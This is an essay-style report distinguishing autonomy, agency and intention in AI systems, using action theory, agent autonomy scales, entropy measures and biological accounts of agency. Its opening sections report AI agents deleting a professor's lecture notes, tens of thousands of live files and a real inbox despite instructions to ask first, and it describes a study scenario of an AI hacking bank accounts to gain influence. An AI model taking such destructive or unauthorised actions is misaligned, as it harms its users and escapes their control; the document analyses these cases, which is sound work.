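# Autonomy, Agency and Intention in AI Systems: Three Properties Distinguished

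## Three questions about what a system does

People readily ascribe autonomy, agency and intention to human beings, more hesitantly to animals and companies, and lately to computer programs. Philosophers have long disputed what each property is, and courts consider intention when they decide how severely to treat a harm. The words took on a new practical use around the end of 2024, when companies began to market AI systems that carry out whole tasks for a user. Descriptions of those systems often use the three words interchangeably.

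William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI system Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes "by accident", found one wrong page reference, and not edited the notes. In a second message, Claude blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* and NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

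Did the system start the deletion itself? Baude had asked for page numbers, and no person picked the command that removed his files. Did the system have a goal of its own that the deletion frustrated, or was the deletion a failure only by Baude's standard? And did it intend to delete those files? The messages suggest some answers, since "by accident" implies that it had no such intention and "carelessness" implies that it fell short of a standard. But a system trained on human writing can produce such an apology whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the words. The Tom's Hardware reporter wrote that the files seem to have been deleted by accident "rather than of its own volition", which makes starting an action sound the same as intending its result.

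This report uses three working definitions. Autonomy is the capacity to start actions that take effect outside the system without an outside party choosing each one. Moral philosophers often use the word for something much stronger, directing oneself by motives or principles one endorses on reflection, which is better called "self-government". Agency is having goals with normative force, meaning goals that set a standard by which the system itself, and not only its user, succeeds or fails. A clock that runs slow fails to meet its owner's standard, but it has no standard of its own. Intention is the state a system reaches when it has evaluated its options, prefers one and is committed to it.

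This set of questions combines ideas from several sources. The idea that one must initiate one's action in order to act at all is familiar in action theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* states it in those terms. The idea of standards internal to a system owes most to philosophers of biology, and the idea of commitment comes from Michael Bratman's theory of plans.

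### From language model to AI agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce a reply, the computer picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers make these probabilities useful by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to fit an enormous quantity of writing. They then train the model further on examples, ratings and tasks with checkable results, until its continuations read as competent answers to requests. The output is still only text, so a model on its own can produce the sentence "delete the file" without deleting anything.

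Engineers call a model an AI agent when it runs inside a program, or wrapper, that lets it act, whether or not it has agency. The wrapper gives the model instructions from the developer and the user, along with a list of tools, such as functions for reading a file, searching the web or running a command. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the output marks the task as finished. The agent's memory is mostly the text of earlier steps, plus any notes the wrapper saves. The instructions are also text, so an instruction to ask before deleting makes the agent more likely to ask, but it can still delete without asking unless the wrapper prevents that. Goldman (2026) reported one such case in *Fortune*. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using an agent built on the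 OpenClaw software. It had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but it then deleted her real inbox despite an instruction to pause and ask for confirmation.

### One event, several descriptions

Much of the modern philosophy of action starts from two works, Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Although they disagree on a good deal, they established what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action. On this conception, intentional action is the basic notion and action in general derives from it, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. For Anscombe and the early Davidson, the two are identical.

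Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Anscombe and Davidson would count this as one action, intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event was intentional under some description. If her arm had hit the switch while she was asleep, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action. In 1970 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued instead that alerting the burglar can be a separate action, generated by turning on the light. On both views, she can do something unintentionally only by doing something intentionally.

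In Anscombe's example, a man moving his arm up and down at a pump is also pumping water, replenishing a house's water supply, and poisoning the people who live there. She tests which of these descriptions are intentional by asking "Why?" in a special sense. If asked why he is moving his arm, he answers that he is pumping; if asked why he is pumping, he answers that he is filling the supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention explains that each answer is often a further description of the same action, and that the series puts the descriptions in order. A person can also be unaware that a description of their action is true. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. Holding someone responsible for an action under some description requires asking whether they knew, or should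 have known, that the description applied.

A second deletion shows what this analysis can and cannot settle about AI systems. A developer told a Claude coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but here pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the folder, the deletion followed those pointers. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it removed about 7,300 files that were meant to go and 48,218 that were not. "Clearing out the old test copy" and "destroying the live files" are both true descriptions of the same cleanup. If the cleanup was intentional under the first description, then destroying the files was an unintentional action of the system, just like alerting the burglar. Everyone would grant that a human had cleared out the folder intentionally, but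 whether the coding agent did is in dispute, and the pattern of deleted files cannot settle it.

### Reasons and causes

Both philosophers took from Aristotle the idea that a piece of reasoning called a practical syllogism lies behind an intentional action. Its major premise corresponds to the agent's goal, and its minor premise to the agent's view of how to reach it. The woman at the switch has the major premise that it would be good to have light in the room and the minor premise that flipping this switch will light it. The conclusion is the flipping. No such syllogism ends in alerting the burglar, because she neither wanted to alert a burglar nor believed that the switch would do it. The agent does not have to recite the syllogism, but she must hold its premises, and they must make sense of her action from her point of view.

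Davidson treated the premises as mental states. He used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude towards some kind of result together with a belief that the action will bring it about, and he held that primary reasons cause actions. Someone who wants both to light the room and to signal to a neighbour may flip the switch only to send the signal. Both reasons fit the action equally well, so fit alone cannot determine which one she acted on. According to Davidson, she acted on the reason that caused the movement.

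Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, places Anscombe among the anti-causalists, for whom the answers to "Why?" bring out an order of means and ends already present in the action. In the Davidsonian picture, as Frederick Stoutland puts it in a passage quoted by Leiter Reports (2011), beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, which in turn cause events outside the body. Most philosophers have followed Davidson, and the result is the standard theory of action, which holds that behaviour is intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. Many of its defenders now count intentions among those states, as states not reducible to desires and beliefs. They also use the theory to explain how an agent starts an action, which is by having its own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it.

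The words "in the right way" are there because of cases like one Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. A mental state of the right kind has caused the movement it was about, but the climber did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the most persistent problem for the standard theory has been to say in general terms how deviant chains differ from ordinary ones. The same problem arises for AI systems. If an engineer found a state inside a system that represented an outcome, and the outcome then followed, that would not be enough to show an intentional action, because it also matters how the state led to the outcome.

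### Agency as the capacity for intentional action

The working definitions treat agency and intention as separate properties, which conflicts with the standard conception of agency. On that conception, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally, so a system can't have agency without being capable of intention, or the reverse. A philosopher who holds this view will take the question of whether Claude has goals it can fail by its own standard as an indirect way of asking whether Claude can intend anything at all.

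There are still good reasons to separate them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. One can also keep the standard theory but narrow it to one central kind of agency, leaving room for others that need no mental representation. Wong argues that philosophers have skipped a step. They ask when behaviour is something an agent does and when it merely happens to the agent, as when someone raises an arm or the arm rises because of a magnetic pulse to the brain. That question presupposes that the thing is an agent. Nobody doubts this of healthy adults, so nobody stopped to argue for it, but with an infant, an insect or a computer program, the first question is whether it is an agent at all.

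On the standard conception of agency, intention distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens. Anyone who allows agency without intention needs another way to draw that distinction, and the candidate is goals with normative force.

The standard theory, taken in full, does not quickly settle whether AI systems have agency either. It requires desires, beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about when a thing has those. Daniel Dennett held that a thing has them if ascribing them to it successfully predicts its behaviour, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to an AI system. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really have the right content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have any.

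### "Agency" and "autonomy" in AI research

Computer scientists took up the word "agent" without this history. In their classic AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make agents the subject matter of the field. An agent in their sense takes in information about its surroundings and acts, implementing a function from the series of its inputs to its actions. Wong points out that they don't defend the premise that such systems act. In later literature, agency is more often confused with autonomy than with intention. Wong quotes Pär Ågerfalk's 2020 definition of agency as the "capability of machines to act autonomously, but on behalf of humans, organisations and institutions". Some writers in enactive cognitive science, which studies minds through the activity of living bodies, also treat the two concepts as practically synonymous, according to *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*.

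Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an AI agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and they sort systems into five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the output determines which branch of the program runs; at the third, which tool runs and with what settings; and at the fourth, whether the loop continues. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code. People hand over more choices at each level, so this is a scale of autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues call these "levels of agency" and describe systems as "more or less autonomous (or agentic)". Citing the philosophers, they doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because these systems are not known to have mental states, and they say this is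 why they frame their analysis around autonomy.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) make the substitution most explicitly, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They adopt a definition from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, which describes agents as systems able to perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions across several domains with limited external control. They say they use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only part of the definition their experiments vary. That is a fair reason, but the shorthand affects how readers understand the results. Their participants read about an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. In the "low agency" version, the user chose both the goal and the hacking. In the "medium" version, the user asked for money and the AI chose the hacking. In the "high"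 version, the AI also chose the goal, having inferred that money would increase its influence.

Participants rated how far the AI caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 62.2 in the low version, 79.5 in the medium and 78.1 in the high. Under the working definitions, the step from low to medium adds autonomy, because the system now picks the action. The step from medium to high adds something closer to agency, a goal that did not come from the user, but the ratings in those two versions did not differ significantly. With 56 and 52 people in those two groups and a single story about banks, this is weak evidence that the source of a goal never matters to such judgements. But using one label for both steps makes it easy to miss that only the first significantly changed the ratings. Carro and Lagnado attribute the change to autonomy, but explain it by saying that people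 pick out whichever party acted "knowingly, purposefully, and without external constraint", which is how they define *intention* of the action.

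## Autonomy: starting actions that take effect in the world

Choosing an action, as the AI did in two versions of Carro and Lagnado's bank story, is only one part of starting it. A trigger has to set the process off, and selection inside the system has to settle which action follows. The system also needs an output channel, such as a hand or a software tool, and the output has to change something outside the system. When Claude deleted Baude's files, the trigger was his request about page numbers. The model selected a command, and the wrapper ran it, erasing his lecture notes.

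Any one of these parts can be missing while others are present. Suppose a professor writes a script that deletes one named folder whenever he clicks a button. The click is a trigger, and the script has a channel and deletes a real folder, but it selects nothing because the professor chose the deletion in advance. A language model without tools selects words but has no channel for deleting anything. If a person reads its advice to delete a file and does so, that person made the choice. An agent in a sealed simulation selects actions and has a channel for them, but it can delete only simulated files. A model that no program is calling has no trigger, so it computes nothing.

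By this standard, even a thermostat is autonomous, since nobody chooses each time the heating comes on. However, a thermostat has only two outputs, and its maker fixed the rule that ties them to the temperature. An AI agent tidying a folder could put together thousands of sequences of commands, and nobody specified in advance which one it would use. Autonomy in the working sense therefore comes in degrees, depending on how much of the selection happens inside the system.

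### What it takes for the agent to be the one who starts

Philosophers widely agree that an agent starts its own actions, but they disagree about what starting an action is. Opponents of the standard theory, such as Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor, think that causation by the agent's mental states leaves out the most important thing, the agent's power to begin an action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their position, an agent can begin an action spontaneously, for no reason and without any earlier intention. In their view, reasons may influence the agent, even decisively, but the action still comes from this power, which cannot be reduced to being moved by reasons.

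There are two main accounts of this power. Agent-causalists hold that the agent itself, a thing that persists through time, causes the action, and that this causation cannot be reduced to events inside the agent. Volitionists hold that actions come from acts of will that have no cause. Both accounts have met heavy criticism. C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that causation by a persisting thing leaves the timing of an action unexplained. If the agent was there all morning, its presence does not explain why the action happened at noon. Davidson thought that naming the agent as the cause explains nothing. Volitions, if they take place in the brain, seem to need causes like everything else there, and calling them basic does not explain how the agent controls them.

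The standard theory has its own problem. If beliefs and desires do all the causing, it is hard to see what is left for the agent to do. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, describe a related regress. Muscles move an arm, motor neurons drive the muscles, and the motor cortex drives the motor neurons. One can keep tracing the causes back without finding a criterion for which brain activity started the movement.

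Their solution combines the two views by modelling an agent as a system with two levels. The higher level contains states such as beliefs and desires, and follows laws that the lower, physical level does not determine. The agent's own contribution is a change in the higher-level states. Feedback control then adjusts the physical states until they match, much as a heating system brings a room to a new temperature setting. Ohmura and colleagues argue that a physical system could work like this without breaking any physical law, but showing that a brain or an AI system is built this way would take separate evidence.

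The working definition of autonomy requires that the selection happen inside the system, whatever kind of state does the selecting, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The standard theory also requires those states to be mental, and agent-causalism requires an irreducible power to start actions. A coding agent can therefore be autonomous in the working sense without ever starting an action by either philosophical standard.

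### Self-government

Self-government, the stronger sense of autonomy, goes back to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, a person is autonomous when they act on principles that their own reason lays down, and those principles have to hold for every rational being. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applies this to machines. He counts behaviour as autonomous if it can be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons that the system itself could give. His example is a household robot that has stopped washing the dishes. Its owner may know the program well enough to predict this. But if the robot can explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water, and if it can regularly hold conversations like this, the owner can reasonably treat it as an agent.

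Hooker then argues that a machine like this must be ethical. If a reason justifies an action for me, it justifies the same action for anyone in the same position. Suppose I lie because it is convenient. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would be useless. My reasoning therefore contradicts itself. Incoherent reasoning cannot explain behaviour as something done for reasons, so on this account unethical behaviour is not autonomous action.

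Harry Frankfurt gave a different account of self-government in 1971, based on desires about desires. A smoker wants a cigarette, which is a first-order desire. She may also want that craving not to move her to act, which is a second-order desire. When someone wants to have a desire and to be moved to act by it, Frankfurt says they identify with it. He thought that caring about one's own motives in this way separates persons from other agents.

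Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. J. David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent could never disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman preferred long-term policies about which desires to count as reasons, because such policies help keep a person's life coherent over time. Alfred Mele replied to Velleman that no desire could play the agent's part, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He added that the standard theory was meant only to explain intentional action, not its most refined forms.

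A smoker who lights up against her own wishes fails Frankfurt's test for self-government, yet she still starts the action. She is autonomous in one sense but not the other, and arguments about AI sometimes begin with one sense and end with the other. Hooker opens with the fear that autonomous machines may "wreak havoc", and answers that a truly autonomous machine is an ethical one. He points out himself that the word has two readings. But people are afraid of machines that select their own actions without anyone in control, and such a machine may have no self-government, so his argument is no reason to fear it less.

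### Tollon on autonomy and moral agency

Arguments about blame can make the same mistake. Robert Sparrow wrote in a 2007 article on military robots that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand", although he took no position on whether machines could be fully autonomous. Tollon responds in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* with the case of a drone. People program its target before take-off, and it then carries out the strike without further control. The people at the target turn out to be civilians. The drone is autonomous in the engineering sense, but nobody would hold it morally responsible, because humans made the error.

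This is an easy case, since people selected the target and the drone selected at most how to reach it. A drone that picked its own targets would be a better test. Even so, Tollon is right that inferring responsibility from autonomy takes a further argument. The case shows that autonomy is not enough for responsibility, but it leaves open whether a moral agent needs autonomy.

Tollon argues that point against Deborah Johnson, who writes on computer ethics. She and Merel Noorman distinguish the engineering sense of autonomy, operating independently of human control, from the moral sense, freely choosing how to act. They reserve the moral sense for human beings and make it a condition of moral agency. Tollon objects that this relies on a disputed theory of free will, in which human choices are free only because prior causes do not determine them. If moral agency required that kind of freedom,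 we would have to settle the free will debate before we could say whether any machine or human is a moral agent. He recommends keeping autonomy and moral responsibility separate.

The objection works against Johnson's version of the condition, but not against every version. Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires leaves open whether prior causes determine our choices, and Tollon himself lists less contentious accounts of autonomy, such as acting in accordance with one's aims or acting free of manipulation. Someone could make self-government of this kind a condition of moral agency without accepting the theory of free will that he criticises.

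He also objects to the engineering sense. Developers prepare a system, run it, repair the errors they find and run it again. Its abilities come from this joint work, so he thinks "autonomous" misdescribes how people design AI systems. This is a fair point about who deserves credit for the abilities, but who prepared a system is a separate question from who picks its actions while it runs, just as it is for children prepared by parents and teachers.

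### Five levels, defined by what the user does

Engineers have to decide when an agent should stop and ask, so they need a more practical definition than either philosophical account offers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. Feng and colleagues rank systems by the role left to the user, whereas Mitchell and colleagues ranked them by how much of the program a model's output controls.

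| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when called on | Plans the work and invokes or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and requests changes |
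| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or faces a risky step | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates its levels with one agent that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, the user tells it to drop the data analysis for now, and it redrafts the plan. At level 5, the agent reads the literature, downloads data, writes the code and delivers a finished report. Because the model, tools and computer stay the same and only the user's role changes, autonomy can be a design decision and need not simply grow with ability.

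Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency so that developers and regulators can adjust each independently. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" used loosely for whatever prompts an action. An agent with more tools has more agency in this sense. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

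Their distinction does not concern goals that a system can fail by its own standard, so it is not the one between autonomy and agency in the working definitions. The calculator example also shows that working without supervision is different from selecting one's actions. If the incoming data determine every calculation, the agent selects almost nothing, however long it runs alone. Conversely, a level 4 user who approves everything without reading it has only nominal control over what the agent does. Feng and colleagues raise this concern themselves, noting that an agent that can earn money as soon as a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that needs no click.

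They also argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot measure autonomy, because benchmarks score how many tasks an agent completes, and its autonomy can change while its abilities stay fixed. They propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it reaches that rate. However, the result still depends on the agent's ability. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails is highly autonomous by their definition, since its designers built it to work alone, but it would get a low level in the test because it needs so much help to succeed.

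The same problem affects a popular measure of progress in AI, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a range of tasks and then has a model attempt them. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs. It also does not measure whether the model finds work for itself, because the evaluators assign every task.

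A longer horizon makes more autonomy practical, since a user can hand over a larger job and leave more of the choices to the system. But developers could require a model with a very long horizon to get a person's approval for every command. It would then take no action on its own, though it would be as able as before to finish the tasks unaided.

### Measuring autonomy in bits

In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) proposed a more abstract, quantitative measure, which they called tentative. Roughly, a system is autonomous to the extent that its present state helps an observer predict its next state, even when the observer already knows what the environment has been doing. The score is zero if the observer can predict the system perfectly from the environment alone.

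The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, counted in bits. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, give a version that looks back only one step. Write Sₙ for the system's state at step n and Eₙ for the environment's. The autonomy A is then

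A = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who knows only the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the system's present state. Here are the results for three systems, each with two possible states, 0 and 1.

| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the environment and the present state | Autonomy |
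|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a coin tossed outside it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses its own coin at each step | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Alternates by an internal clock of unknown phase | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copier scores 0 because anyone who sees the outside coin knows what the copier will do. The system with its own coin also scores 0. Watching the environment doesn't help to predict it, and neither does knowing its present state, since each toss is independent of the last. The clock alternates between 0 and 1. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle it started has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state, and seeing its present state removes that uncertainty, so the clock scores 1 bit. If the observer already knew the starting point, there would be no uncertainty to remove and the clock would score 0 as well.

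One bit is the highest possible score for a system with two states, so the clock is as autonomous as such a system can be, even though it has no goals. A switch stuck in an unknown position would also score 1 bit, because an observer who knows its present state can predict its next state exactly. Bertschinger (2009), in a short research report also called *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the stuck switch is an extreme case of it. The measure is stricter than the working definition because it would give 0 to a machine that moved a lever whenever its own coin came up heads, which would count as starting actions in a very thin sense. It is also looser, because it gives 1 bit to the stuck switch, which does nothing.

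The formula also attributes the outcome entirely to the system when the system and its environment determine it jointly. Suppose a system changes its state whenever an outside coin lands heads and otherwise stays as it is. The next state can't be predicted from the coin alone, but it can be predicted from the coin and the present state together, so the system scores the full 1 bit. Yet the present state alone doesn't help predict the next state either.

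Systems that control their surroundings pose another difficulty. If a system writes a plan in a notebook and reads it back later, the notebook is part of the environment, so an observer who has read it already knows what the system will do. The system scores low because it used its surroundings as a memory. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend leaving the environment out and measuring only how well the system's present state predicts its next one. When the system and environment influence each other, they propose a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact. This version still cannot separate the system's contribution from the coin's in a case like the coin that flips the system's state.

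The notebook problem is serious for AI agents, whose working memory is mostly the text of earlier steps. If that text counts as part of the environment, a model whose internal numbers stay fixed during a task scores 0, because anyone who knows the text has nothing more to learn from the model's present state. The same agent can score high if the text counts as part of the system. The measure takes the boundary between system and environment as given, so it cannot settle where that boundary lies. Scores can also change with the task. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared this measure with several others on small simulated agents that had evolved to navigate a space. She points out that scores calculated from observed behaviour depend on the test environment as well as the agent.

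### The objection that a prompt always comes first

One could argue that no present AI system starts anything, because a prompt or a schedule always comes first. Even Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent begins with a user's request. In another of their examples, a chatbot calls on a medical agent, which replies with questions. They still count the chatbot as the user, because the medical agent was responding to its request.

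Human actions have triggers too. People act because the phone rings or because they are hungry. If an earlier trigger meant that the agent did not start the action, people would start very few of their actions, perhaps only the uncaused acts of will that volitionists describe. *What is Autonomy?* (Collier, 2002) includes responding to both external and internal stimuli in its definition of an autonomous system, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

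Whether the system selects its action depends on how much the trigger fixes. If a user types an exact command and tells the agent to run it, the trigger fixes everything, so the user has made the selection. Baude's request fixed very little. It was compatible with opening one document and changing a few numbers, and evidently also with deleting his syllabus. Entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the action once the trigger is known, roughly measures this difference. But randomness also adds entropy, as in a system that tosses a coin after every request, so entropy alone doesn't show selection. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some of the difference between two runs of the same request comes from chance. The better sign of selection is that later steps depend on the system's own earlier ones, as when an agent writes a plan and then follows it.

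The objection does point to a real difference. A person acts all day without being asked, whereas an AI agent with no prompt or schedule does nothing. Some of this depends on the wrapper. If the wrapper lets an agent schedule its own next run, the agent chooses that trigger, much as a person does by setting an alarm, although the sequence still began with a user's request. If the user instead schedules a run for seven every morning, the agent has no control over when it acts but may still decide nearly everything it does once the run starts.

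## Agency: goals that a system can fail by its own standard

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. Suppose its sensor drifts and reads 20 when the room is at 15. The owner is cold and can fairly call the device faulty, but the device detects no problem. Now suppose the sensor works but the boiler has broken. This time the device detects a gap between the reading and the setting, and keeps signalling for heat. Even so, the gap matters only because somebody wants a warm room.

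Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself. Control systems like thermostats evaluate themselves continuously by measuring their distance from a target, but people choose the target. An image classifier that learns from labelled examples does not evaluate itself, and its trainers supply the labels that count as correct. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, can judge a whole course of behaviour by its results, though people still write the rule that assigns the rewards. Some researchers reward a system for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, which leaves the criteria for success more open. Rafiee and Sutton think that no AI system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

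A goal has normative force for a system when missing it is the system's own failure, and this depends on where the criteria for success come from. A planet has no standard to miss, since it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A heart that pumps weakly is a bad heart by a standard that doctors did not invent, but nobody thinks a heart is an agent. To be an agent, a system must therefore pursue a goal as well as have a standard it can fail.

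Philosophers have proposed four sources for such standards: the struggle to keep existing, a history of selection or learning, the commitments of a reasoning being, and the success of predictions.

### Staying in existence

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. One is individuality, meaning that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody groups them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell needs no observer because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

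Another condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by the energy the system spends, but a gliding bird spends very little and is still acting. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but for most of the drop, a diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff are in nearly the same physical situation. Their solution is to look for changes that the system makes to the terms of the interaction:

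dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions governing how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change the other. The third equation breaks this symmetry because the system's state changes some of the conditions, labelled p, during some interval T. When the diver's legs push off from the rock, the diver goes from interacting with solid ground to free fall. A gust of wind could do the same to someone by accident, but an agent makes such changes systematically and repeatedly.

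The remaining condition is normativity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they are not actions, because they answer to no norm of the person's. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to these cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does it generate the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
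| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by chemical gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The norms come from the precarious existence of living things. A bacterium is a network of chemical reactions that has to keep rebuilding itself, and if the reactions go wrong for long enough, it falls apart. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium, whether or not anyone is watching. When it swims towards food, it is doing what it must to survive.

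Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, present artificial systems lack even minimal agency on their account. A language model stored on a disk stays intact for years while doing nothing, and an AI agent that botches a task is not harmed by the failure. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers would be closer to meeting their standard, because it would stop running if it did badly. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest it could mean maintaining its battery, hardware or learned skills.

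It is hard to get from what a system needs to what it ought to do. A bacterium needs sugar to go on existing, but that does not explain why it ought to go on existing. A candle flame also draws in the air and melts the wax that keep it burning, yet nobody thinks it has failed when it goes out. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a bacterium, unlike a flame, regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. That is true, but regulation explains how the bacterium survives, not why its survival should set a standard.

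People also pursue goals that work against their survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues account for this by allowing norms to come from self-sustaining psychological and cultural forms of life. But if a pattern of behaviour can generate norms without its own metabolism, it is harder to rule out that a pattern in a computer could do the same.

### Selection and learning

Many philosophers of biology explain the heart's function by its history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart is therefore supposed to pump blood, even if disease prevents it from doing so. Tyler Burge moved from functions to agency by looking at what whole animals do to meet their needs, so that eating counts as an action and a heartbeat does not. Fred Dretske looked instead at learning, which is easier to apply to machines.

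Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings it food. The bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state has become something like a belief that red pellets are there, and the pecking is an action because this belief controls it. A thermostat also has an internal state that is correlated with temperature and switches on the heating, but it did not learn this connection, because its maker wired it in.

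Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning when evolution or design could set up the same one. Butlin (2022) grants in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the learning requirement needs more defence. One possible defence is that agents need some independence from what their designers knew.

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, the program compared each answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make the right answer more likely. Patterns of activity inside AlexNet came to correlate with pandas, and learning made them cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions, although it does not seem to pursue anything. It performs the function of classifying images, much as a heart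 performs that of pumping blood.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, meaning outputs that a system produces because they make something possible later. AlexNet's answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action affects the situation the system faces next, and the reward does not indicate which action would have been best. The system has to learn which actions lead to situations where large rewards are available.

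A common method, Q-learning, shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player in a game can take either a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or a key worth nothing. The key opens a chest worth 10 points, which also ends the round. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error.

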